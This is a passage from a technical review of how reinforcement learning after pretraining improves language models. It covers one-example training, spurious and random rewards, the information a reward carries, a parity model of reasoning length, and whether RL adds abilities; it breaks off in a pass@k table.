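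*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites work by Malladi and colleagues and by Ren and Sutherland as recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear. The evidence is mixed. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues note that the results of Malladi and colleagues include cases where the approximation fails. They also show that developers can keep training closer to the linear range by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. With a penalty of strength λ, their bound on the distance after training for time t is proportional to (1 − exp(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. Their theory assumes a squared-error loss, and their experiments use supervised training with LoRA.

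The kernel description may suit reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning or distillation, because Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's weight changes were 10 to 100 times smaller. The kernel would also explain part of the LoRA result. Thinking Machines point out that LoRA on all layers has approximately the same kernel as full training, so the two should learn in the same way at first. LoRA on the attention layers alone omits most of the weights that make up the kernel, and it learned more slowly.

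*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies the linear view to a single step of reinforcement learning and splits the kernel into two parts. One part depends only on how similar the network's final hidden states are in the two contexts. These states are often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the similarity is positive, the effect of this part is that rewarding a token in one context also raises that token more than any other in the second context. Training on a few solutions could therefore teach a general preference for certain tokens, like the preferences for "To" and for step breaks.

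Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident, since it rewards tokens the model already tends to produce. The explanation is incomplete, because the same mechanism lowers the probability of tokens in responses with below-average rewards. His formula also covers only one step. The error in each step shrinks with the square of the learning rate, but the kernel can change over hundreds of steps.

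Cai and colleagues report that the weights move along straight paths, but this does not settle whether the network stays in the linear range, which depends on how the outputs respond to the weights. The merging experiment by Wu and colleagues is more relevant, since averaging two models' weights gave a model that did worse on MATH than either of them or their shared base. In the linear range, the averaged model's logits would equal the average of the two models' logits in every context, and it would be surprising if that made the model worse than all three. Comparing the averaged model's logits with that average would show whether the linear approximation had failed for that pair.

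## Why can a handful of examples, or even wrong rewards, produce large gains?

A language model can gain almost as much from reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem as from training on more than a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Alibaba's small open model for mathematics. Other researchers then found that some models improve even when the rewards are wrong or random. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from the base model and the training procedure.

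### One problem, sampled two million times

To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues trained the model for 500 steps on 1,209 problems and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every pass through the data. They ranked the problems by how much this accuracy varied across passes. They then returned to the base model and trained it with GRPO on a single problem, using batches of 128 copies and sampling eight responses to each copy.

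The top-ranked problem is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The base model usually gets every step right except the last, finding the cube root of 2,048 (about 12.70). The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The base model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in only 6.3%.

Training on this problem raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 72.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 73.6%. Training on a geometry problem that ranked thirteenth worked about as well as training on the full set, with an average of 35.7% over six benchmarks compared with 35.9%. All these scores are slightly too high, because the researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version that did best on the benchmarks.

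The choice of problem mattered less than one would expect from the ranking. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems one at a time, including some from the middle and bottom of the ranking, and 12 of these runs raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 28 to 38 points. Of the other two problems, one had a wrong stored answer and one was so hard that the model almost never earned a reward.

The model learned to solve its training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. Training on the sail problem raised average accuracy another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on the geometry problem raised it 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's responses to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual nonsense, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

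Wang and colleagues attribute the late gains to an entropy bonus, which keeps the responses varied enough that the model still makes occasional mistakes. If 99.5% of responses are right, about five of the 128 groups in a batch contain a mistake. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.6 and each right answer +0.4, so rare mistakes still produce sizeable updates. Without the bonus, accuracy improved little after step 150. They conjecture that the bonus makes the model try new ways of writing solutions and that training on the problem penalises those that fail, but they leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

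### How much of the gain needs a correct answer

Wang and colleagues also trained the model with weaker signals, including a format reward, which is 1 for any response with an answer the checker can read, right or wrong. They compared the results with training on correct answers:

| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One problem, reward for the stored answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
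| One problem, format reward | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| One problem, entropy bonus alone for 20 steps | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| No training, one solved problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the stored answer | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| 1,209 problems, 90% of stored answers wrong | 67.8% | 31.2% |

The format reward alone produced 80% of the gain from training on one problem on MATH-500, and two-thirds of the average gain. Only 60% of the base model's responses to MATH-500 put an answer in the required box, and about 40% ended in repetition. Accuracy still rose from 35.8% to 74.6% when a second language model judged the responses and ignored the box, so the gain did not come only from getting credit for answers the model already gave. The model may also have reached the right result more often because it learned to finish an answer without repeating itself.

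Changing the stored answer to the sail problem also separates the effect of the reward from the rest of the training. With the accurate answer, 12.7, the best MATH-500 score was 73.4%, about the same as with 12.8. When the stored answer was a large number that the model never guessed, no response earned a reward, but the score still reached 64.4%, probably because of the entropy bonus. The score was lowest, at 57.0%, when the stored answer was 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give.

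A prompt containing the solved sail problem raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat this kind of prompting, which requires no training, before anyone claims that it improved reasoning. Measured against the prompted model, the gain from reinforcement learning is about four points instead of 28.

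### Where one example is not enough

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested several of these results on other models and tasks. They measured how well a model matches a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it measures much the same thing as response coverage. They conclude that one example can replace a full dataset only when the model already matches the task well. When it doesn't, one example generally still helps on the task it comes from, but substantial learning requires ordinary training with accurate rewards.

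Wang and colleagues' results with other models fit this conclusion. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the extra mathematical training, rose from 3.2% to 43.6% on MATH-500 when trained on the sail problem alone and to 57.2% when trained on the full set of about a thousand problems. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.9 points on average from one problem and 11.7 from the full set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.5 points from one problem and 2.3 from the full set, and these gains are close only because neither kind of training helped much.

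### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of math problems, using rewards that did not track correctness. In one run, each response received a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability. In another, they kept only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

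Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues note that rewarding wrong answers may still reinforce mostly correct reasoning, since many of those answers are close to the right one. This can't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on the answer, so researchers have looked for other explanations.

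One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens a useful habit that Qwen2.5-Math already has. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 and then wrote the output itself, since it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math by 15 points without further training, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

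Code cannot be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing code, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500 as much as before. They suggest that training also reduced unwanted behaviors such as repetition. Before reinforcement learning, the model is also unusually sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same group, reports that replacing the default prompt with a meaningless one raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points. That is nearly as much as random rewards raised it, so the starting score of 49.4% understates what the model could already do.

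### How clipping turns noise into a direction

The habit explains what training strengthened, but not why a random reward would strengthen anything. If the advantage A does not depend on the response, the average update is

E[A · ∇log π] = E[A] · E[∇log π] = 0

because both factors are zero. It might seem that correct answers would benefit because the model produces more of them, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, then so are most of the penalised ones.

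Clipping breaks this balance when the model takes several steps on one batch. Once a token's probability reaches the upper clipping limit, further rewards have no effect on it, but penalties can still lower it, so random rewards push it down on average. As in ordinary training, the upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones, which favours whatever the model already tended to do. The lower limit has an opposing effect, so the net direction depends on which limit has the larger effect.

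Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways, two of which took only one step per batch so that no probability could reach a limit. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. Without clipping, runs with different random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, as expected from noisy updates that average zero. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper but made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, and warns that low entropy can also lock in a poor solution.

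### Had the model seen the test?

A competing explanation is that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining, and that reinforcement learning helped it recall the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to this data contamination. They confirmed part of the claim by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21% of the questions word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 4%.

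But they also found gains from random rewards on a task that neither model appeared to have seen. On the Operation puzzles from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed not to depend on prior knowledge, neither model completed a single question word for word. The scores before and after training were:

| Model and task | Before training | Random reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
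| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation puzzles | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation puzzles | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a strong match between model and task predicts these gains better than contamination does. They measure this match by pass@k over many samples. Single-sample accuracy would not have predicted the pattern, because Qwen2.5-7B started with higher accuracy on BBH, where random rewards hurt, than on MATH-500, where they helped. A strong match does not guarantee gains, however. Wu and colleagues count both models as well matched to KOR-Bench's Counterfactual puzzles, but rewarding wrong answers lowered both scores there.

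Contamination may still account for part of the gain in mathematics. Shao and colleagues also tested their models on a 2025 competition held after the models' training data ended. Rewards unrelated to correctness changed accuracy on it by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. However, these problems are hard, so the gains could also be small because better habits do not help much with them.

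*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that particular layers switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It tests this on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which it treats as leaked. That rule would also include questions that the model got right because it had stopped repeating itself, so the experiment does not show that recall causes most of the gain.

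### Random rewards on narrow and broad prompts

Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When they trained it on 100 math problems, entropy stayed low and accuracy improved. When they used 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high. Accuracy barely improved on the MATH benchmark and fell on problems from another competition.

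OLMo 3 did not benefit from either training set. With 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding and instruction following, the supervised fine-tuned version collapsed on all three tracked benchmarks after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics problems, entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly limited to mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from about 65% to 62%.

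The prompt sets differed in both size and subject. Shao and colleagues got their gains with about 40,000 mathematics problems, which suggests that the subject matters more than the number of prompts. A run with 100 conversation prompts and another with 10,000 mathematics problems would separate the effects of size and subject.

Clay and colleagues explain the narrow case by saying that likely responses receive more random rewards, which strengthens them. But likely responses also receive more penalties, as the calculation above shows, so this explanation needs clipping or another source of imbalance. It also does not explain how much accuracy OLMo lost. If training only strengthened the most likely answers, a model that was right 86% of the time should have improved.

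### How much information a reward carries

The information in a reward limits what a model can learn from it. A pass-or-fail reward that is 1 with probability p carries on average

H(p) = −p · log2 p − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p) bits

A reward that only marks a response as a success or failure provides, on average, at most 1 bit of information when half of responses succeed and about 0.08 bits when 1% do, because nearly all responses then fail. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely strategies takes log2 1000, or about 10 bits. Training therefore needs at least 10 responses when half succeed and about 124 when 1% do. It reaches these minimums only if every reward rules out as many strategies as possible. Even if the model has to try the strategies one at a time, it needs only about 500 tries on average to find the one that works.

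Selecting a strategy the model already has takes far fewer guesses than learning arbitrary new content from pass-or-fail rewards. Finding one strategy among 1,000 takes about ten bits, as does finding one fact among 1,000 possibilities. But a strategy, such as writing code or stopping after the answer, applies to every problem, so the model has to find it only once. Learning 10,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,000 possible values, takes about 100,000 bits. By trial and error this would take about 5 million guesses, while a text that states the facts gives each one directly.

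The rewards in the one-problem experiment carried even less information than the limit of one bit per response, which would allow about 2 million bits for the 2 million responses the model produced over 2,000 steps. The checker compared every response with the same stored answer, so anyone who knew that answer could predict every reward, and all the rewards together could carry no more information than the answer. The base model gave that answer 6.3% of the time, so learning it is worth log2(1/0.063), or about 4 bits. The rewards also showed which format the checker accepts, which adds a few more bits. The choice of this problem out of 1,209 could add at most another 10. This is too little information to teach the model much mathematics it did not already know.

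Rewards carry little information, which is also why Thinking Machines expected low-rank LoRA to be enough for reinforcement learning. In round numbers, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each give at most 320,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each of the 3 million weights in a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised training can supply far more information per response. A 1,000-token solution carries 300 nats, or about 430 bits, if the model's average loss on it is 0.3 nats per token.

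### Why a checker can help without adding information

The count limits how many arbitrary facts a model can learn from rewards, but not how much it can work out from what it already has. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but someone who knows only the rules can become a much better player by practising.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why reinforcement learning often beats direct training on the same data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training a reward model can only lose information from the preference data, and sampling from the language model cannot add any. On this reasoning, training the language model directly on the preferences should work at least as well.

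Swamy and colleagues compare several explanations and find the most support for one that applies when checking an answer is simpler than producing it. On these problems, a simple reward model is easy to learn from the data. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, which leaves fewer policies to tell apart using the data.

Suppose there are 2^40 possible policies but only 2^10 simple reward models. Choosing a policy directly could take 40 bits of data. Choosing a reward model takes 10 bits, after which we can compute the best policy for it without more data. This advantage disappears if checking an answer is as complicated as producing one. Even with less data, the search for the best policy may still require sampling a very large number of answers if the base model rarely produces good ones.

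In RLVR, the developer usually writes the checker, so the model does not need preference data to learn what counts as correct. Training can then use computation to make correct answers more frequent, including on problems the base model solves only occasionally. This can improve the model even if the rewards contain only a few bits of information.

### How far a gain on one prompt spreads

No existing theory predicts how much answers to one prompt will improve after training on another. If training mostly acts like adding the same vector to the model's activations on every input, as the steering-vector experiments suggest, some of the gain should carry over to many other prompts. But we still couldn't predict which ones would benefit or by how much.

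Training on a problem from another subject can help more than training on one from the subject being tested. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on one number theory problem raised accuracy on number theory to 66%, while training on a precalculus problem raised it to 82%. The difficulty of the key step does not fully explain the gains either. Average accuracy reached 35.0% after training on the full sail problem, but 30.0% after training on only its hardest step, calculating the cube root of 2,048. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full problem helps more because it makes the model practise a longer chain of reasoning.

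The coverage theorems do not address this question, because they concern average reward over the same distribution of prompts that the model trains on. The neural tangent kernel does predict the effect of one small step, since it measures how an update in one context changes the logits in another. But Wang and colleagues made up to 16,000 updates (eight per training step for 2,000 steps), and the kernel may change over that many. One test would be to calculate the kernel between a training problem and several hundred test problems before training, and check whether the test problems with the largest values improve most.

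## Can a solvable model show reinforcement learning finishing what pretraining began?

The theories discussed so far start from the base model's probabilities, or from the features of a frozen network, without deriving either from next-token training. A fuller account would follow one model through both stages and explain why pretraining doesn't fully learn a task and why training on reward then works so quickly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, by Nikolaos Tsilivis, Eran Malach and colleagues, does this for one artificial task.

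### One task with two kinds of demonstration

The task is to compute the parity of d bits. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the parity is their product, so it is +1 when the number of −1s is even. Every training sequence begins with d random bits. A short demonstration then gives only the parity, while a long one gives the running products in order, ending with the parity. For the bits −1, +1, −1, the short answer is +1 and the long answer is −1, −1, +1. A share p of the demonstrations is long, and these long demonstrations represent the rare worked solutions in internet text.

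Short demonstrations are very hard to learn from. Someone who knows 49 of 50 bits has only an even chance of guessing the parity, so a partly correct rule does no better than a coin flip and provides no signal for training. Theorists believe that the number of short demonstrations a neural network needs grows exponentially with d. Long demonstrations divide the task into easy steps, because each new token is the product of the previous token and one input bit.

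### What next-token training leaves undone

A model that minimises next-token loss matches the frequencies in its data. With p = 0.25, it writes long answers in 25% of its samples, and these are always right. It guesses in the other 75% and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5%.

Greedy (temperature-zero) decoding does worse. The first output token equals the first bit in every long answer and in half of the short ones, so it equals the first bit 62.5% of the time. When it does, the answer continues with probability 0.25/0.625, or 40%, and otherwise stops. Greedy decoding therefore copies the first bit and stops, which gives the right parity half of the time.

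In general, the probability of continuing is 2p/(1 + p), which is above 1/2 only if p is above 1/3. Below that threshold, the model could solve every problem by writing a long answer, but greedy decoding never produces one.

### How reward doubles the odds of a long answer

The simplest algorithm that Tsilivis and colleagues study is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). In each round, it samples answers from the model, discards those that receive no reward, and trains the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss.

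Suppose 5% of the model's answers are long at the start. Out of 1,000 samples, 50 are long and right, and 950 are short, of which 475 are right. STaR keeps 525 answers, and 50 of these, or 9.5%, are long. The model learns to match this new share, but it still can't compute the parity in one step, so half of its short answers in the next round are wrong again. Long answers succeed twice as often as short ones, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer:

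| Round | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 : 19 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 : 19 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 : 19 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 : 19 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 : 19 | 62.7% | 81.4% | 100% |

Greedy accuracy jumps in the fourth round, when the share passes 1/3, although the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Answers also become longer, even though length is not rewarded.

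The share of long answers grows only because the model cannot learn the short route. In the fixed-action softmax model, each prompt has its own list of probabilities, so one round of discarding wrong answers would leave only right ones. Long and short answers would then earn the same reward, and the share of long answers would stop at 9.5%. The same would happen if the network trained on a single prompt, because it could memorise that prompt's parity. The parity model therefore does not explain the large gains from training on one problem.

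The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/p. A model that writes one long answer in a million needs 19 rounds to pass the threshold. But collecting 100 long answers per round takes 100 million samples in the first round and about 200 million over all the rounds, so the total grows in proportion to 1/p.

Training also narrows the model's outputs. Each prompt has three likely answers: the long one, the right short one and the wrong short one. If long answers start at a 5% share, the entropy of the whole answer rises from 0.86 nats to 1.10, when all three are equally likely, and then falls towards zero as the long answer's probability approaches one. All of this narrowing comes from removing a method that often fails. The model does not reproduce the loss of variety among equally good answers.

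The result could not have been predicted from response coverage, because a model that only flips a coin needs two samples on average to get the right parity, and the model with 5% long answers needs almost as many, 1.9. The coverage guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the policy's features can represent the reward. In the parity task, a policy that answers in one step has no features that can do this, and a coin-flipping model has no long answers for reinforcement learning to make more frequent.

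### What the theorem assumes

Tsilivis and colleagues prove these results for a series of linear predictors, one for each output position, plus one that determines whether to stop after the first token. The first predictor receives only the input bits. Each later one also receives the tokens written so far and the products of the latest token with every input bit. To continue a long answer, it has to learn which of these products is the correct next token. Training uses stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a penalty on large weights.

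The pretraining theorem covers p up to 3/4. The model almost exactly matches the share of long answers after a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/p. Greedy decoding then fails if p is below 1/3 and succeeds otherwise. The second theorem adds STaR, with a reward that checks every step of a long answer. Its proof shows that each round is the same problem as pretraining on a mixture with a larger share of long answers, so the pretraining theorem applies again in every round. About log((1 − p)/p) rounds are enough for greedy decoding to solve every problem. The total number of steps is polynomial in d as long as p shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/d.

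Like the coverage theorems, this result is far from predicting the length of a real run. The bound on the number of steps includes a factor of d^9, which is about 2 × 10^15 for 50 bits. The proof also resets the weights to zero before every round, so the pretrained model matters only as a source of samples. Tsilivis and colleagues note that this makes the bound pessimistic, since real training continues from the current weights. The reset also means the theorem can't explain why reinforcement learning changes a pretrained network's weights so little.

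The linear predictors fail for a different reason than a transformer does. They have no feature for the parity of all the bits, so they could not learn to give the right answer in one step from any amount of data. A small transformer can represent parity, and some transformers did eventually learn to answer correctly in one step with 11 or 12 bits. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the transformers' failure on 50 bits to a lack of samples.

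### Transformers trained from scratch

The main experiments used small GPT-2 transformers, typically with four layers, on 50 bits. Pretraining used 256 new sequences per step for up to 50,000 steps. With 75% long demonstrations, the models soon solved the task. With 25%, greedy accuracy was still about 50% after more than ten million sequences, while accuracy under ordinary sampling matched the formula (1 + p)/2. In runs with 25 bits and many values of p, the threshold was close to the predicted 1/3.

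The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to models pretrained on 25% long demonstrations for 20,000 steps, or about five million sequences. Within 20 rounds, greedy accuracy rose to 100% and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. GRPO needed at most a few thousand sampled sequences to do this. Rewarding only the final answer was enough, and REINFORCE also worked. STaR became unstable when it combined the final-answer reward with a high sampling temperature.

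These gains were fast because the pretrained model could already carry out every step of a long answer and only had to learn to continue after the first token. The timing of reinforcement learning mattered for the same reason. Tsilivis and colleagues started GRPO after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 pretraining steps, and found that starting too early could produce longer answers without good accuracy.

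The results with rarer demonstrations also suggest that the model has to learn the long route first. When 10% of the demonstrations were long, reinforcement learning mostly succeeded after 20,000 pretraining steps (about 512,000 long demonstrations). When 5% were long, it was unreliable after 20,000 steps (about 256,000 long demonstrations) but succeeded more often after 50,000 (about 640,000).

One result does not fit the doubling rule. When the reward checks only the final answer, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 2q, where q is the probability that a long answer is right. In one experiment, each step of the long demonstrations was wrong 10% of the time, and errors carried forward. Over 50 steps, this makes q almost one half, so the odds should hardly change. Yet some combinations of algorithm and sampling temperature still produced accurate models. The paper does not explain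 why. Reinforcement learning may also have made the individual steps more reliable, which the rule does not account for.

### From parity to arithmetic and word problems

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply numbers. Long demonstrations included the steps of the school method, and short ones gave only the product. When long demonstrations were rare, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during pretraining, but reinforcement learning raised it to as much as 100%. The threshold was close to 1/2 instead of 1/3. This would be expected if long and short answers begin with different tokens, because greedy decoding then produces whichever kind is more common. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and 10% long demonstrations, none of the three models learned the long method during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

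The last experiments used pretrained Llama models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which included the reasoning. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every solution, and its answers grew longer. Accuracy and length then kept rising, and the answers stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that the model was now drawing on its original pretraining.

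This later phase is outside the parity theory, which assumes that pretraining and reinforcement learning use the same task and that the data contain correct long solutions. Two models improved under reinforcement learning even when none of the fine-tuning solutions included reasoning. Their answers did not get longer, so a growing share of long answers can't explain the improvement.

### A solvable network that starts from scratch

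An older model, from *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), gives the whole learning curve for a network trained on reward but leaves out pretraining. An agent makes T left-or-right decisions per episode, each based on a random input x, a vector of D numbers. The correct choice is the sign of w*·x, where w* is a fixed vector called the teacher. The agent, called the student, chooses the sign of w·x. In the basic version, the student earns a reward only if all T decisions are right. It then adjusts its weights w to favour the choices it made.

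When D is large, two numbers describe the student's progress, however many weights it has. One is the length of w and the other is its overlap with w*. Together they give ρ, the cosine of the angle between student and teacher. The chance of a correct decision is

P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

and the chance of a reward is P^T. Without penalties, the overlap grows in proportion to (1 + ρ) · P^(T−1). A random student has ρ near 0 and P near 1/2, so with 12 decisions it earns a reward about once in 4,096 episodes. Learning is very slow until ρ has grown, and then it speeds up. Simulations with 900 weights closely followed the equations.

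Patel and colleagues always start the student at random, but their equations can also describe a student with a head start. If ρ starts at 0.5, each decision is right with probability 2/3, and the student earns a reward about once in 130 episodes. At a low learning rate and a fixed weight length, ρ then grows about 18 times as fast as it does from zero.

Penalties for failed episodes shorten the initial plateau, but over a certain range of penalties the equations have two stable solutions, one good and one bad. A randomly initialized student almost always reaches the bad one, while a student that starts close enough to the teacher reaches the good one. In this range, a prior would therefore change the final result as well as the speed of learning.

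Making the reward easier to earn involves a similar trade-off. If the student can earn it by getting only some of its 13 decisions right, it learns sooner but ends up less accurate, because the reward also reinforces some wrong decisions. Patel and colleagues found the same pattern in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where agents with four lives learned faster at first but agents with one life eventually did better.

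The RL perceptron therefore reproduces the plateau and sudden rise and the dependence on how strict the reward is. It assumes random inputs that do not depend on earlier decisions, and a correct rule that the student can represent exactly. The student's outputs cannot narrow, because it always makes the same choice for the same input. It also does not learn quickly from few examples, since the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to the number of weights.

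### When it pays to think before answering

The parity model explains longer answers for one task. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, look for a condition that applies to any task. They add a thought state to the usual decision process. At each step, the agent either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which changes only its thought state and earns no reward. Rewards are never negative, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ below 1.

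They first prove that the best possible policy never thinks. Whatever it would do after thinking, it could do immediately and get the reward sooner. Thinking can therefore be useful only while the policy is imperfect. Suppose the agent is in state s with thought state τ, and a thought action would change τ to τ′. An exact policy-improvement step selects that thought only if

γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every action a on the world

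where v is the expected reward from continuing with the current policy, and q is the expected reward from taking action a first and then continuing. The agent must therefore already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one. Reward can teach it to enter that state, but the better behaviour has to come from its initial policy.

In their example, an agent walks along a corridor of ten positions with a goal at one end. It walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent first switches its thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal from nearby positions, and after ten, it never switches its thought state.

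The parity task meets the condition. Before discounting, a direct guess has an expected reward of 1/2 and a long answer has a reward of 1, so writing out the running products is better if γ^49 is above 1/2, which means γ above about 0.986. The experiments did not discount rewards, so γ was 1. Unlike in the corridor, thinking does not fade in the parity task, because the network can't learn to answer directly in any reasonable time.

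In one experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues added medium-length demonstrations, which skip every second running product and take longer to learn. When reinforcement learning started early in pretraining, a penalty on length made it fail, but when it started after the model had learned the medium-length method, the same penalty produced accurate and shorter answers.

Hanna and Corrado checked whether language models meet their condition by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, every model was right less than 8% of the time. With the partial sums in the prompt, accuracy rose to between 29% and 96%. The researchers supplied the correct partial sums themselves, so the test shows that good intermediate text helps, but not that the models would write it often enough for reward to reinforce it.

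Their gridworld experiment tests that part directly. An agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid and can also output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. During pretraining, a transformer learned to imitate an agent that went to the lower right corner after an A and to the upper left corner after a B, and switched between the two at random. The researchers then used REINFORCE to train the transformer on a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left one, and rewarded it only for completing both.

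The experiment compared agents with and without pretraining, and allowed only some of each to output letters. The agents without pretraining never learned the task. The pretrained agent that could output letters learned it much faster than the one that could not. The share of its steps in which it output letters fell from about 30% to about 15%, close to the rate for a 14-step route that needs two letters. One trained agent output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left.

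To the researchers' surprise, the pretrained agent without letters also made progress. A few downward moves could trigger the habit of walking to the lower right corner, much as the letter A did. Ordinary actions can therefore serve as thoughts if the policy responds to its own history, as a language model's policy does.

In the gridworld, as in language models, reinforcement learning depends on a pretrained policy and increases a useful form of thinking. The gridworld assumes the link between letters and behaviour, because the researchers built it into the pretraining data. Their theorem does not predict how fast the agent learns, because it covers exact improvement of a policy stored as a table with a separate entry for each state, whereas the transformer learned from samples and used the same weights for every state.

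## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only select among existing ones?

In the parity and gridworld experiments, the researchers put the useful method into the pretraining data, so reinforcement learning only had to make it more common. If ordinary language models work the same way, reinforcement learning might do nothing more than reweight the base model's responses. Some researchers find that the base model, given more attempts, can solve almost every problem the trained model solves, but others report trained models that solve problems on which the base model always failed.

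### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k samples. To reduce noise, they drew n samples per problem, where n is at least k, counted the number c that were correct, and averaged

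1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

With one attempt, the trained models were ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. One GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B used 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with 821 others held out. The percentages solved were:

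| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
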